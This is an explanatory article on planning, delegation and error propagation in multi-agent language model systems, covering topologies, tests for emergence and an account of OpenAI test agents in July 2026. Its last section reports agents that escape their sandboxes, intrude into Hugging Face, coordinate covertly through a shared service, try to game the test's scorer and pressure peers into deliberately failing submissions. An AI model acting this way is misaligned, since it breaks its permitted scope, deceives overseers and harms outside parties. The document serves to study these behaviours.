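# Emergent planning and delegation in multi-agent language model systems, and how errors grow in them

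## Agents, roles, plans and errors in a multi-agent system

In research on language models, a *multi-agent system* is a group of two or more AI agents that affect one another through messages, shared files or a shared environment. An *agent* is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that runs in a loop, with tools and a memory, and chooses its next action from what it has seen. People build groups of agents for jobs that are too big for one agent or would take it too long, such as searching hundreds of web pages or moving a large codebase to a new framework. How well the group does depends partly on how good each agent is, but also on which agent does which part of the job, what the agents tell each other, and whether anything catches their mistakes.

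### What an agent is

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To make an agent of it, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models*, engineers add a *harness*: ordinary code that assembles the prompt, calls the model, runs whatever tool the model asks for and feeds the result back in. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop in symbols:

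$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (\alpha_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the agent's history up to step $t$, and $\pi$ is the rule by which the model picks an action $\alpha_t$. The environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$, and $\oplus$ means that the harness appends the new action-observation pair to the history. If an agent searches a folder for "pandas" (a Python library) and gets back "Found 5 files", the search and its result both go into the history, which the model uses to pick its next tool call.

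Nothing in this loop tests whether $o_t$ is true. A wrong search result or a wrong message from another agent goes into the history and can affect every later choice. The history also has a maximum length, the model's *context window*, and the harness cuts text off once the history exceeds it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that saves its plan to a separate memory because the plan might otherwise be lost once the history passes 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

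Kim and colleagues count an agent that rereads and criticises its own draft as one agent, because everything happens in a single loop. A multi-agent system has at least two loops, each with its own history. The agents may well run on the same model, but they differ because their histories contain different information. Each has only as much of the others' work as it receives.

### A report by three agents

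For concreteness, take a made-up case. A town council wants a two-page report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, using public sources only. Three agents do the work. One is the *orchestrator*, which splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The other two are *subagents*, each of which carries out a part that another agent assigned. Handing over a subtask, with the information and authority to do it, is *delegation*. Information changes hands at these points:

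1. The council's request goes to the orchestrator. Anything the council knows but left out, such as how steep the town's roads are, does not go with it.
2. The orchestrator decides to treat costs and other towns' experience separately, and sends one assignment to each subagent. The subagents do not see the council's request unless the orchestrator pastes it in.
3. Each subagent searches the web. Facts and errors both come in from outside.
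4. Each subagent sends back a summary, perhaps forty pages of reading in half a page.
5. The orchestrator compares the summaries, sends a follow-up question if it finds a gap, and writes a draft.
6. A *verifier*, meaning an agent, program or person that checks an output before others rely on it, goes through the draft. Here it is a council clerk who looks up the sources.
7. The report goes to the council, whose members see none of the steps in between.

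The real system that Anthropic describes works much like this, but it can use any number of subagents instead of two, and a final agent adds citations to the claims.

Subagents are useful because each one reads a lot and passes on only a little, which keeps the orchestrator's history short but also loses details. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes an automated code review in which one subagent finds a flaw in the login procedure that is relevant to another subagent's part of the review. The orchestrator has to notice the connection and forward the finding, and critical details are often lost after several such handoffs.

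Subagents avoid the bottleneck when they write to a *shared record*, which is a file, forum or log where agents see one another's earlier work. If the costs subagent notes there that a neighbouring town sold its electric buses after two winters, the other subagent can look into it straight away. Anthropic warns that this arrangement can lead to a loop in which one agent writes a finding, another answers it, the first responds to the answer, and the two keep using tokens without making progress.

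### Who talks to whom

A system's *topology* is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Kim and colleagues distinguish four topologies, and the bus report could use any of them.

| Topology | Who can send messages to whom | How the parts become one result | In the bus report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent to a final collecting step, and to no other agent | The collecting step joins the outputs without comparing them | Three agents each write a report and a program pastes them together |
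| Centralized | The orchestrator to each subagent, and back | The orchestrator checks and combines, over one or more rounds | The arrangement described above |
| Decentralized | Every agent to every other agent | The agents debate in rounds to reach a consensus | Three equals argue out one text |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator to each subagent and back, plus some messages between subagents | The orchestrator combines, after some exchange between peers | As above, but the two subagents can also write to each other |

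Kim and colleagues left even majority voting out of the independent topology, so that any difference from a single agent would come only from working in parallel. Isolated agents that vote on the answer are a different design, and results for one design may not hold for the other.

The number of channels grows faster in a decentralized system than in a centralized one. An orchestrator with $n$ subagents needs $n$ channels, while $n$ peers who all talk to each other need $n(n-1)/2$, which is 3 for three agents and 4,950 for a hundred. A shared record such as a forum connects everyone who reads it, so a system with a centralized design may be decentralized in practice.

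Kim and colleagues also distinguish *communication*, which is passing messages, from *coordination*, which is directing who does what. The two are easy to tell apart in a centralized system, where the orchestrator coordinates by splitting the task and tracking progress, and the agents communicate by passing along findings. In a decentralized debate, agents use the same messages for both.

How well agents coordinate doesn't depend only on whether they can communicate directly. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive. Although the agents could all communicate, over half of them built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. In a pricing game, the researchers removed every direct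 channel between agents that were each trying to maximise profit, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

### Where the organisation comes from

If the bus agents divide up the work, somebody most likely wrote that division into the prompt or the code. Anthropic, for example, prompted the lead agent in its research system to use one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

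The behaviour may also come from training. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems whose designers steer an unchanged model through prompts and workflows from systems in which reinforcement learning or fine-tuning builds the behaviour into the model's parameters. A model trained this way might split up a task sensibly without being told to. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) forecast a general move toward such training, with hard-coded roles fading away and models learning when to start other agents and how to divide work among them.

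Organisation is *emergent* when it arises from the agents' interaction and nobody specified it in prompts, in code or as a training target. Most real systems combine emergent and specified organisation, so the label fits particular features better than whole systems. For example, Anthropic's researchers gave 45 agents an identical prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and had them look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The researchers asked the agents to review each other's findings, so the peer review was not emergent. The agents also came to specialise in particular types of flaw, which may be emergent because their identical prompt could not have assigned them different specialities.

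In Project Sid, a simulation of up to 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, agents became farmers, miners and guards without a script. These roles are only a candidate for emergence. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the models' training data probably contain many descriptions of such roles, and that it is hard to tell a norm that agents worked out together from one they retrieved.

Emergent effects can also be a nuisance. Anthropic found that small changes to the lead agent of its research system could unpredictably change how the subagents behaved.

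### What can pass from one agent to another

*Error propagation* happens when a mistake in one agent's output carries over into another agent's work. Mistakes can be of quite different kinds, and a check that catches one kind may miss another.

The simplest kind of error is a factual mistake. For example, the costs subagent takes the price of a bus from a page that leaves out the charger, the orchestrator copies the figure, and the council gets the wrong total. A clerk can catch this by checking the source carefully.

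When an agent misunderstands its task, every sentence it writes may still be true. Anthropic describes a lead agent that told its subagents only to "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. A subagent that took the council's "buses" to mean school buses would likewise return accurate figures about the wrong vehicles. To catch such an error, the verifier has to compare the draft with the original request, because checking sources will not reveal it. A verifier agent may never have received that request.

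Agents can break a rule without leaving any trace in the report they write. The council asked for public sources only. Suppose one subagent finds a password in a shared folder, uses it to log in to a paid database, and notes in the shared record that this works. The other subagent may then do the same. The finished report could still be entirely correct, and the breach would be visible only in a log of the agents' actions.

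Harmful content is text that does damage when agents act on it or pass it on. For example, a web page might contain a hidden line instructing AI agents to recommend a fraudulent bus dealer. Agents that copy such text accurately spread the harm.

The same handovers can also stop an error. If the two subagents report different prices for the same bus, the orchestrator has a reason to check the price, whereas a lone agent that found only one price would not.

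### From the first frameworks to late 2026

For decades, social scientists had simulated populations of simple agents with hand-coded rules. In 2023, several research groups replaced these agents with language models or had language models work in teams. CAMEL, by Li and colleagues, gave two models complementary roles and had them work through a task, such as writing code, by talking to each other. Generative Agents, by Park and colleagues, filled a simulated town with 25 agents, each with its own persona and memory. In the best-known episode, which van Duijn and colleagues retell, a user's prompt introduced the idea of a Valentine's Day party, and the agents passed on the invitations and attended, though some arrived late. MetaGPT, by Hong and colleagues, introduced structured workflows to limit the spread of invented facts between agents, and AutoGen, by Wu and colleagues, offered a general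 framework for building applications from agents that talk to each other.

By late 2026 groups of agents are ordinary tools, and some are very large. In Claude Code, a programming tool, the main agent sends subagents to search a large codebase in the background. Claude Science, a research environment from Anthropic, has a coordinating agent that can start others. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes the AI Village, which runs 27 agents for eight hours a day with shared goals and a group chat. Lesse (2026), in *The new set of problems for engineers to solve*, describes systems being built in which thousands of agents work persistently on research and hardware design. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of roughly 10,000 concurrent agents proved that the standard equations of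 fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and had the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

OpenAI's researchers organised part of that effort. They sorted the agents into groups, gave different groups different versions of the problem, moved agents over from other problems, and used another AI tool to consolidate the most useful insights from each group for the others. The count of 2.7 million messages cannot show how 10,000 agents divided the work inside their own group, or how many of the messages contained a mistake and how many corrected one.

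For any such group, we need to find out what organisation the agents form, including how much of it comes from a designer, and whether their interaction makes errors larger or smaller. To judge the effect on errors, we compare the group with a *solo baseline*, the result of one agent doing the same task with the same total budget. Kim and colleagues measured average group results from 80.8% above a single agent's to 70% below, depending on the task and the topology.

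## Testing whether roles and plans arose without being assigned

A pattern in what agents do is not proof that they worked it out among themselves. Say three copies of a model write the bus report with no assigned roles, and agent 2 ends up handling the costs. The agents may have settled that through their messages. But the prompt may also have introduced agent 2 as "the analyst", the split may have come up in only two runs out of ten, or any copy of this model might start with the costs. Six checks help to tell these explanations apart:

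1. Read everything the designers supplied, including names, personas, tool lists, rewards and the order of steps. If a role is in there, they assigned it.
2. Check that roles last, both within a run and when you repeat it. If a different agent does the costs every hour, the group has tasks but no roles.
3. Cut off communication, including shared files, and run the group again. If the pattern survives, the agents did not need to talk to reach it.
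4. Run each agent alone. If one agent gets the group's result by itself, the result is no evidence of cooperation.
5. Compare with chance. Agents that choose at random also differ from one another, and over a short run some will look like specialists.
6. Compare with a habit that all copies of the model share. Twenty copies with the same preference will look as if they had agreed on something. Changing the scenario's wording, or the model, can expose this.

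None of the experiments below went through all six.

### What the prompt already contained

In the simulated town of *Generative Agents* (2023), the user gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party from 5 to 7 p.m., and gave another, Maria, a crush on a third, Klaus. Isabella asked Maria to help her decorate a café for the party, Maria invited Klaus, and five agents turned up at 5 p.m. Nobody had told the agents to spread the word, decorate, ask each other out or attend.

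The goal and the time therefore came from the user. The guest list is a better candidate for emergence, since it depended on which agents met, what they told each other and what they remembered. Without conversation, the news would probably not have spread beyond Isabella. The decorating and the romantic date are weaker evidence because the model may have retrieved them from its training data, as with the Minecraft roles in Project Sid. An agent with a crush and a party to attend could probably think of asking for a date without a group.

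Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle and did not give them even a goal. They described the bar in the prompt, told agents inside whether it was comfortable or too crowded, and let agents message others nearby. In all ten runs, attendance tended to settle slightly above 12, the number at which the bar became uncomfortable.

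The researchers attribute the agents' clustering at the bar partly to social preferences that the model picked up in training. When they replaced the bar with a library, the agents did not cluster in the same way. The agents did respond to crowding once they were inside the bar, choosing to stay where they were 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. But no joint decision is needed to explain why they went there in the first place. The same may be true of the choices in Anthropic's swarm, where over half the agents built a ray tracer or a compiler.

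### A score that rises without any division of labour

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a division of labour that became almost completely fixed. They simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds, with five random seeds per condition. Twelve agents belonged to two families, and six had no relatives. In each round the agents discussed who should produce which of three goods, then each decided how to split its labour. The program pooled the goods within each community and shared them out according to the agents' preferences. When the agents started with equal skills, a "lock-in" score rose to 0.972. When they started with complementary skills, with each group better at a different good, the score rose faster and reached 0.985.

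The score is a cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. In the version that Ji and colleagues use to justify the metric, it compares how agent $i$ divides its labour, $\boldsymbol{\ell}_i$, with its skills, $\mathbf{s}_i$:

$$\text{lock-in}_i = \frac{\boldsymbol{\ell}_i \cdot \mathbf{s}_i}{\|\boldsymbol{\ell}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{s}_i\|}, \qquad \mathbf{s}_i^{(t+1)} = \mathbf{s}_i^{(t)} + \boldsymbol{\ell}_i^{(t)}$$

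The second equation is the simulation's learning rule, by which agents get better at whatever they work on. An agent with skills (2, 2, 2) that spends all its time on the first good begins with a score of 0.58. After 30 rounds, its skills are (32, 2, 2) and its score is 0.996, without any involvement from other agents. An agent that splits its time equally among the goods scores exactly 1 from the first round without specialising at all. If all 18 agents made only the first good, the average score would also approach 1. The formula never compares one agent's work with another's, so a high score can't show that the agents divided the work among themselves.

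Elsewhere the paper defines lock-in using the agent's consumption preferences instead of its labour. This doesn't help much, because lock-in will also drift toward 1 for an agent that ignores everybody and produces goods in the proportions it likes to consume.

Ji and colleagues specified in advance each agent's family membership, skills, preferences and moral bias, as well as the initial closeness between agents. They also prompted every agent for its own labour plan and up to three plans for others. They added modules for emotion, moral judgement and social identity, which were meant to produce the social order. Lock-in was 0.971 with all three modules and 0.979 without them. They conclude that stable specialisation is "largely LLM-native", but the learning rule is a simpler explanation.

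The modules did affect whom the agents made plans for. Without them, the share of labour proposals that agents addressed to themselves rose from 56% to 86%. The paper lists identical figures for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini on most of these measures. Two different models are unlikely to produce such matches, so it is safer to count them as one result. Testing for a division of labour would require measuring how much the agents' labour choices differ from each other's, and then repeating the runs without the discussions.

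### Roles without labels, and reward without cooperation

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) applied more of the checks. They trained small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, to play three cooperative games. At each decision, an agent picks from a short menu of possible actions, such as "clean dirt" or "eat apple", and ordinary code carries out the movements. The agents don't send messages. They share one frozen base model, but each has a private *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that training can change. All agents are trained on the same team score.

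In Cleanup, seven agents share a river and an orchard. Apples grow only while the river is clean enough, and only eating apples adds to the score, so at least one agent has to clean without any direct reward. Untrained agents scored zero. After training, teams built on the model Qwen3-4B averaged about 93 apples per episode over five training runs. In the one run that Mao and Perrault examined agent by agent, three agents ate 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and ate none, and one barely moved.

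Lasting roles emerged in training without anyone specifying who should clean, since the prompts contained no role labels and the training target was the team's apples. But the design made room for such roles, because the menu named both jobs and Mao and Perrault gave the agents separate adapters so that they could come to differ. When they trained one adapter for all seven agents, the agents behaved alike and collected 0.10 apples on average. With separate adapters but free-form commands instead of the menu, all seven agents ate apples, and the biggest eater changed from episode to episode.

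Mao and Perrault checked who did what on only one training run, which limits the evidence for the split. The three eaters' counts add up to about 175 apples, nearly twice what a whole team usually collected, so either that run was far from typical or the counts cover more than one episode.

In the game Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, cook them, plate the soup and deliver it. In a layout called Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can reach everything needed for a soup. Training raised deliveries from 0.20 to 6.80 per episode, but this increase alone doesn't show that the cooks learned to work together. They never passed an item over the counter. One cook used 69% of its choices to load onions and also handled all the later steps, while the other waited in 72% of its choices. In the solo check, Mao and Perrault ran each cook alone, and one delivered 4 soups and the other 2. The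 waiting cook may have helped, since the pair delivered more than either did alone, but it did so without a hand-off.

In the Forced Coordination layout, one cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window. The trained pair delivered 7.57 soups on average, while an untrained pair delivered none. The trained pair could only have done this by handing over onions. Each agent also delivered none when tested alone, but that isn't evidence about the agents, because the layout makes it impossible for any cook to make soup alone.

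Reward can also understate a change. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from six patches, and a patch dies once they have eaten all its apples. Training raised the harvest only from about 77 to 98 apples. But the untrained agents had destroyed all six patches by about halfway through, while the trained agents kept about 2.5 alive to the end. Roughly two of the trained agents harvested while the rest waited. Waiting was idleness in the kitchen task, but here it preserved the patches, so one can't identify a role by counting actions without knowing what the task requires.

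### Plans in a shared record

*TerraLingua* (2026) starts twenty agents on a grid where they must find food to survive. Each agent lives for at most 100 steps and can reproduce. Agents can also leave written notes for others to read, edit or destroy. Runs last up to 3,000 steps, so a long plan has to pass through many generations. In one chain of notes, records of first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to a protocol for sharing energy, and then to a detailed master plan. Later notes combined this material with maps of food. This looks like joint planning that continued beyond any one agent's lifetime.

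The amount of specialisation and planning reported depends on who labelled the logs. Claude models read them, attached tags from a fixed list, such as "division of labor", and then checked their own tags against the logs. This is a reasonable way to handle thousands of pages, but these agents constantly announce that they are cooperating. One wrote that it was "continuing to support our shared resource pool as part of the rotation schedule". Checking whether it followed any schedule would require looking at its movements.

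Each agent's prompt also listed its personality traits, and these reappear in the roles. In one guide, the agents recommended that those high in openness explore unknown areas and that conscientious ones optimise routes, so these roles came almost directly from the prompt. However, the Claude models also found high levels of specialisation in runs where the researchers had left the traits out. Agents may specialise without them, or the models may label behaviour as specialisation too readily.

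The most useful comparison is a condition in which agents could write notes but not see them, though they could still send direct messages. Of the eight conditions, this one had the lowest rates of tags for division of labour (0.213) and collective memory. This suggests that agents did much of their organising through notes, although the taggers also have less evidence when logs contain no readable notes. The loss of organisation did not shorten the life of these populations, which lasted 2,251 steps on average, against 1,671 in the main condition.

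On average, 41% of the agents in a community read a note written there, compared with 6% of agents outside it. Part of this gap results from how the communities were defined, because the researchers grouped agents by their contacts, including exchanges of notes.

### Comparing a group with chance

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) offers a statistical test for *synergy*, which is information about what happens next that the agents carry jointly but not individually. The test doesn't rely on anyone's interpretation of a log.

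For example, suppose two agents each pick "high" or "low" in every round. Their picks are random, except that rounds in which they pick the same alternate with rounds in which they pick differently.

| Agent A now | Agent B now | Next round |
|---|---|---|
| low | low | they differ |
| low | high | they match |
| high | low | they match |
| high | high | they differ |

If you know only what A picked, the next round is still a coin toss, and the same goes for B. If you know both picks, you can predict it with certainty. The pair carries one bit of information about the next round, and all of it is synergy. In general, the information that two agents $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about an outcome $Y$ splits into four parts:

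$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Redundant} + \text{Unique}_1 + \text{Unique}_2 + \text{Synergy}$$

Redundant information is available from either agent, and unique information from only one of them. One of Riedl's scores screens a whole group for synergy:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ describes the group as a whole at time $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is what agent $k$ does. In the example, $V_t$ is whether the picks match. It predicts perfectly whether they will match in the next round, which is worth one bit, while each agent's pick alone gives no information about this, so $S = 1$. If two clones instead both say "high", then both say "low", and so on, and $V_t$ is their shared pick, the group again predicts its next state perfectly, but so does each clone, so $S = 1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. Because the formula subtracts redundant information once for each agent that carries it, a group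 can have some synergy and still get a negative score.

Riedl applied this to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent names a number, and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents aren't shown each other's guesses or told the size of the group. Their only feedback is "too high" or "too low". If they all react alike, the total swings back and forth, so they need to react differently from one another. Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts: plain instructions, a persona for each agent, and personas plus an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

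To see what chance would produce, Riedl shuffled the records in two ways. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made each guess, which removed any lasting roles. The other shifted the agents' sequences in time, which kept each agent's habits but broke the alignment between agents.

About 3.5% of the groups individually had a p-value below 0.05 on this score. Chance alone would give about 5%, so the test does not establish synergy in any particular group. When the p-values are pooled across groups, the combined value is below $10^{-16}$ under each of the three prompts. A version of the score that corrects for small samples is also significantly above zero under all three. The pooled evidence suggests a weak tendency toward synergy across many groups.

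The prompts had a clearer effect on the kind of organisation. Personas led to more stable differences between agents, and the added instruction led to more still. The combined guesses of three agents helped to predict the group's next error only with that instruction, and even then the third agent added almost nothing to the best pair. The success rate did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better.

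Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a general rule that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This rule makes claims of emergence falsifiable. They acknowledge that the answer depends on how researchers define parts and redundancy, and which outcome and timescale they choose. The full calculation becomes intractable with six or more variables, so researchers examine pairs or triplets, or use a rough overall score.

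A more basic limit is that the calculation uses only the agents' behaviour, so it cannot by itself show where their organisation came from. A designer who writes complementary roles into the prompts can also produce synergy, and Riedl's personas show how easily a prompt creates stable differences. One still has to read the prompts to find out whether the roles were assigned.

### From simulations to deployed systems

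Researchers can use a simulation to show that a kind of organisation is possible and to find what makes it disappear, because they can rerun the same small world with one thing changed. This is harder with a deployed system, where the job may happen only once, people intervene during it, and the surroundings change.

Simulations are much less useful for showing how common such organisation is. Five seeds are too few to estimate a rate, and the models in these experiments are small or well behind the best ones in use in late 2026. The jobs are also ready-made in these games. Agents in Cleanup can do little except clean and eat, whereas agents on a software project first have to work out what the jobs are. In a deployed system, a division of labour that looks spontaneous may come from the model's training target, which outsiders usually can't inspect.

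The solo check also means something different outside the kitchen. Real tasks seldom have a wall that stops one agent from doing the whole job, so whether one agent could do it depends on how capable it is and how much time and computing it gets. A result that required a team of weak agents may require only one strong agent, and then it is no longer evidence of cooperation.

To apply these checks to a working system, an operator needs the agents' prompts, a log of each agent's actions, and saved states from which to rerun part of the job with messages switched off or with a single agent. The prompts should include those that agents write for each other, because an orchestrator that tells a subagent "you are the tester" has assigned a role even if no human did. It is best to keep these records from the start, since agents may organise themselves unexpectedly, as isolated test agents at OpenAI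 did in July 2026. Finding out whether self-organised roles lead to better work than assigned ones requires a separate comparison of results.

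## How isolated test agents at OpenAI built a working organisation in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and gave each one its own *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. But about 1,200 of the agents found a place to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, split up work, took assignments from coordinators and made rules about who could change what. About 700 of them also left their sandboxes and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

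*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents organised. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. At OpenAI's offices, they studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) came out on the same day, along with a longer technical report.

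### Tasks without a solution

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to get hold of a hidden string, the *flag*, which proves that it broke in. For some of the programs this is impossible. The test's makers did not intend that, and they put the share at 30–40%. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 are 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely as any other to come up there. (Some of the 198 may just be very hard.)

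An agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops, but a stuck agent continues until it uses up its compute budget. This took days for some of these agents, which left them time to try things the task didn't call for. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up on the board. The stuck agents had little to offer each other on their individual tasks, since they had different programs to break, but they could all benefit from a way to pass without solving the task, and a trick that worked for one might well work for the rest.

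Something similar had already happened in May, when an agent in a training run could not get a file its task required and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Some tasks were blocked by mistake. SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports that Eric Wallace of OpenAI told a security conference about a task for which the team had forgotten to upload the file.

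### A call for help and a successor

The agent that started the July board later named itself PHASEONE10841. Its task was to break a decompression program, and it concluded that the flaw was useless because nothing else in the program read the flaw's output. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal service for installing software, and that it could leave them text there. On the evening of 8 July it posted a short request for ideas about a bug with "no consumer".

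Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The first message gave almost no context, but agents often understood such messages at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks.

About ten hours after the board began, another agent introduced itself and asked for the founder's notes. It had the same task as the founder and much more budget left. The founder reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted a file with its findings and unfinished projects. The file showed that the founder had already inspected a piece of source code, so the newcomer skipped that step. The founder kept working for a while with its remaining budget.

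The newcomer soon became the board's main coordinator. It saw "too many duplicate efforts" and reasoned that it should build a way to delegate, "not own everything". On one early project it took some parts and offered others to two agents. One of these assignments named the part to take, the parts already taken, and where to report back. This was a better briefing than the one-line instruction that led Anthropic's subagents to research the same supply chains twice. By about 1 p.m. on its first day, the coordinator had sent 31 assignments.

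The coordinator went on to send hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Agents often passed on parts of the work they received. Of 30 agents that the researchers picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that descended from one of the coordinator's assignments. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere between about 17% and 48%.

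The coordinator reached many agents, but most delegation happened without it. The topology was decentralized because every agent on the board could read and write to every other agent, and several coordinators directed work through the same open channel. The coordinators could only use persuasion to get agents to carry out assignments.

### One wrong belief and the work it created

By the time of the handover, the agents could compute the flag for any task. One agent had suggested the method within an hour of the board's first message, and another later checked the result against a flag it had retrieved. In OpenAI's version of the test, an agent could have received full marks by submitting the computed flag.

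Some of the agents had read the paper and code that ExploitGym's makers published, which describe a second check on whether an agent got the flag by using the intended flaw. OpenAI had left that check out, but the agents assumed it was there and concluded that a computed flag would get them disqualified. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had merely seen its computed flag, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at theirs.

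The founder passed its notes to its successor, including the correct information that the flag was known and the false belief that the scorer was strict. The coordinator, which was itself poisoned, then organised hundreds of agents to get past a check that did not exist. Wijk and colleagues believe that this work made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the intrusion into Hugging Face began. The intrusion grew out of the same effort, since the agents hoped to find information there about how the test was scored. Many of them had had the correct flag for days. OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame" (metagaming is reasoning about how a test is scored) and notes that it did not improve the agents' scores.

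No agent on the board corrected the mistaken belief because it came from a good source, which was right about the published version of the test. The agents also had almost no way to find out that the belief was wrong, because an agent stops running once it submits its answer and never receives its mark.

Agents on the board did correct mistakes when evidence kept coming in. The virtual machines they ran on sometimes reset, and an early theory was that the machines ran short of memory. The theory lost support after agents whose machines had reset without using much memory posted counterexamples. Another agent said that resets came at regular intervals and predicted the next one. When it didn't come, others quickly pointed this out. Some agents later rushed an experiment because of a similar forecast, which also turned out to be wrong. The same agents could drop one false belief within hours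 and keep another for days, most likely because every agent could see whether a reset had happened, but none could see a score.

### Recruiters and volunteers

To learn anything about the scorer, an agent had to submit its answer in a way that would send information back to the others, and doing so could make it fail its own task. The first volunteers came forward on 9 July without a recruiter. The coordinator then appointed long-running agents as recruiters to find more, preferably ones with little budget left. On 11 July, after a dozen or more agents had offered help, one recruit's submission revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

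This is good evidence that the group could do something its members could not. An agent can't learn what happens after its submission, however long it runs, so it needs others that are still running. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached several of the board's milestones alone. They also point out that the agents never found a general way past the scorer, which was their actual goal, and that it's hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

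Recruiters could be pushy. One agent promised to take part in a risky experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it that it was poisoned and so had no score to lose, that the result could "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. The recruiter apparently also asked it to submit a deliberately wrong flag. The agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and seems to have given in, although the researchers did not confirm that it went through with the experiment. The recruiter was mistaken about the score, because the agent could have passed with the flag it had already seen.

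### Rules, and agents that ignored them

Hundreds of agents were using the same files and tools, and they began to interfere with each other's work. To manage this, they came to use a small vocabulary. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone for now, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to tell others to stop. The "owner" of a shared item was the one agent responsible for it.

These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, only agent B was supposed to change a shared file. The file disappeared and B did not answer. Agent D had a copy, and weighed breaking the single-writer rule against having no file. It looked up how an earlier agent had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when none did. B later came back and thanked D.

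Other agents followed the letter of a rule but not its purpose. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none arrived. Another reacted with alarm when it found that someone had overwritten its files despite its HOLD. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that a peer's automatic updates were blocking its own queue and that the peer had "ignored our pause requests".

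One convention that spread among the agents was the personal mailbox. On 9 July, an agent set one up because the main message list had become too long, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, a second agent, apparently independently, had the same idea and posted instructions for using its mailbox. A few minutes later it tried to reply to a colleague the same way, but the colleague had no mailbox yet. The colleague started using the system about five hours later. A few hours after that, another agent saw a new mailbox, judged the convention useful, and copied it. Its own mailbox eventually held 124 entries. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted keys, though one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

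Only 5% of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could sort by type were openly organisational, such as plans, task claims, holds and vetoes (3,810 of about 70,000, not counting files). More than half shared information or ideas. The true share of coordination is higher, because they sorted messages by their opening letters and so counted an assignment that began like a reply as information.

### What the agents wrote about helping peers

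Agents shared most discoveries freely, even when they had nothing to gain. In their reasoning, they wrote that a tool would help the board but not themselves, or that it would be unfair to keep a finding from others who had their own deadlines. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades of favours and didn't notice agents free-riding, for instance by working on their own task and leaving the general work to others.

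An AI model also labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the intrusion. These agents all joined during the busiest hour, and each could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts at such tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for opportunities | 44 |
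| An assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

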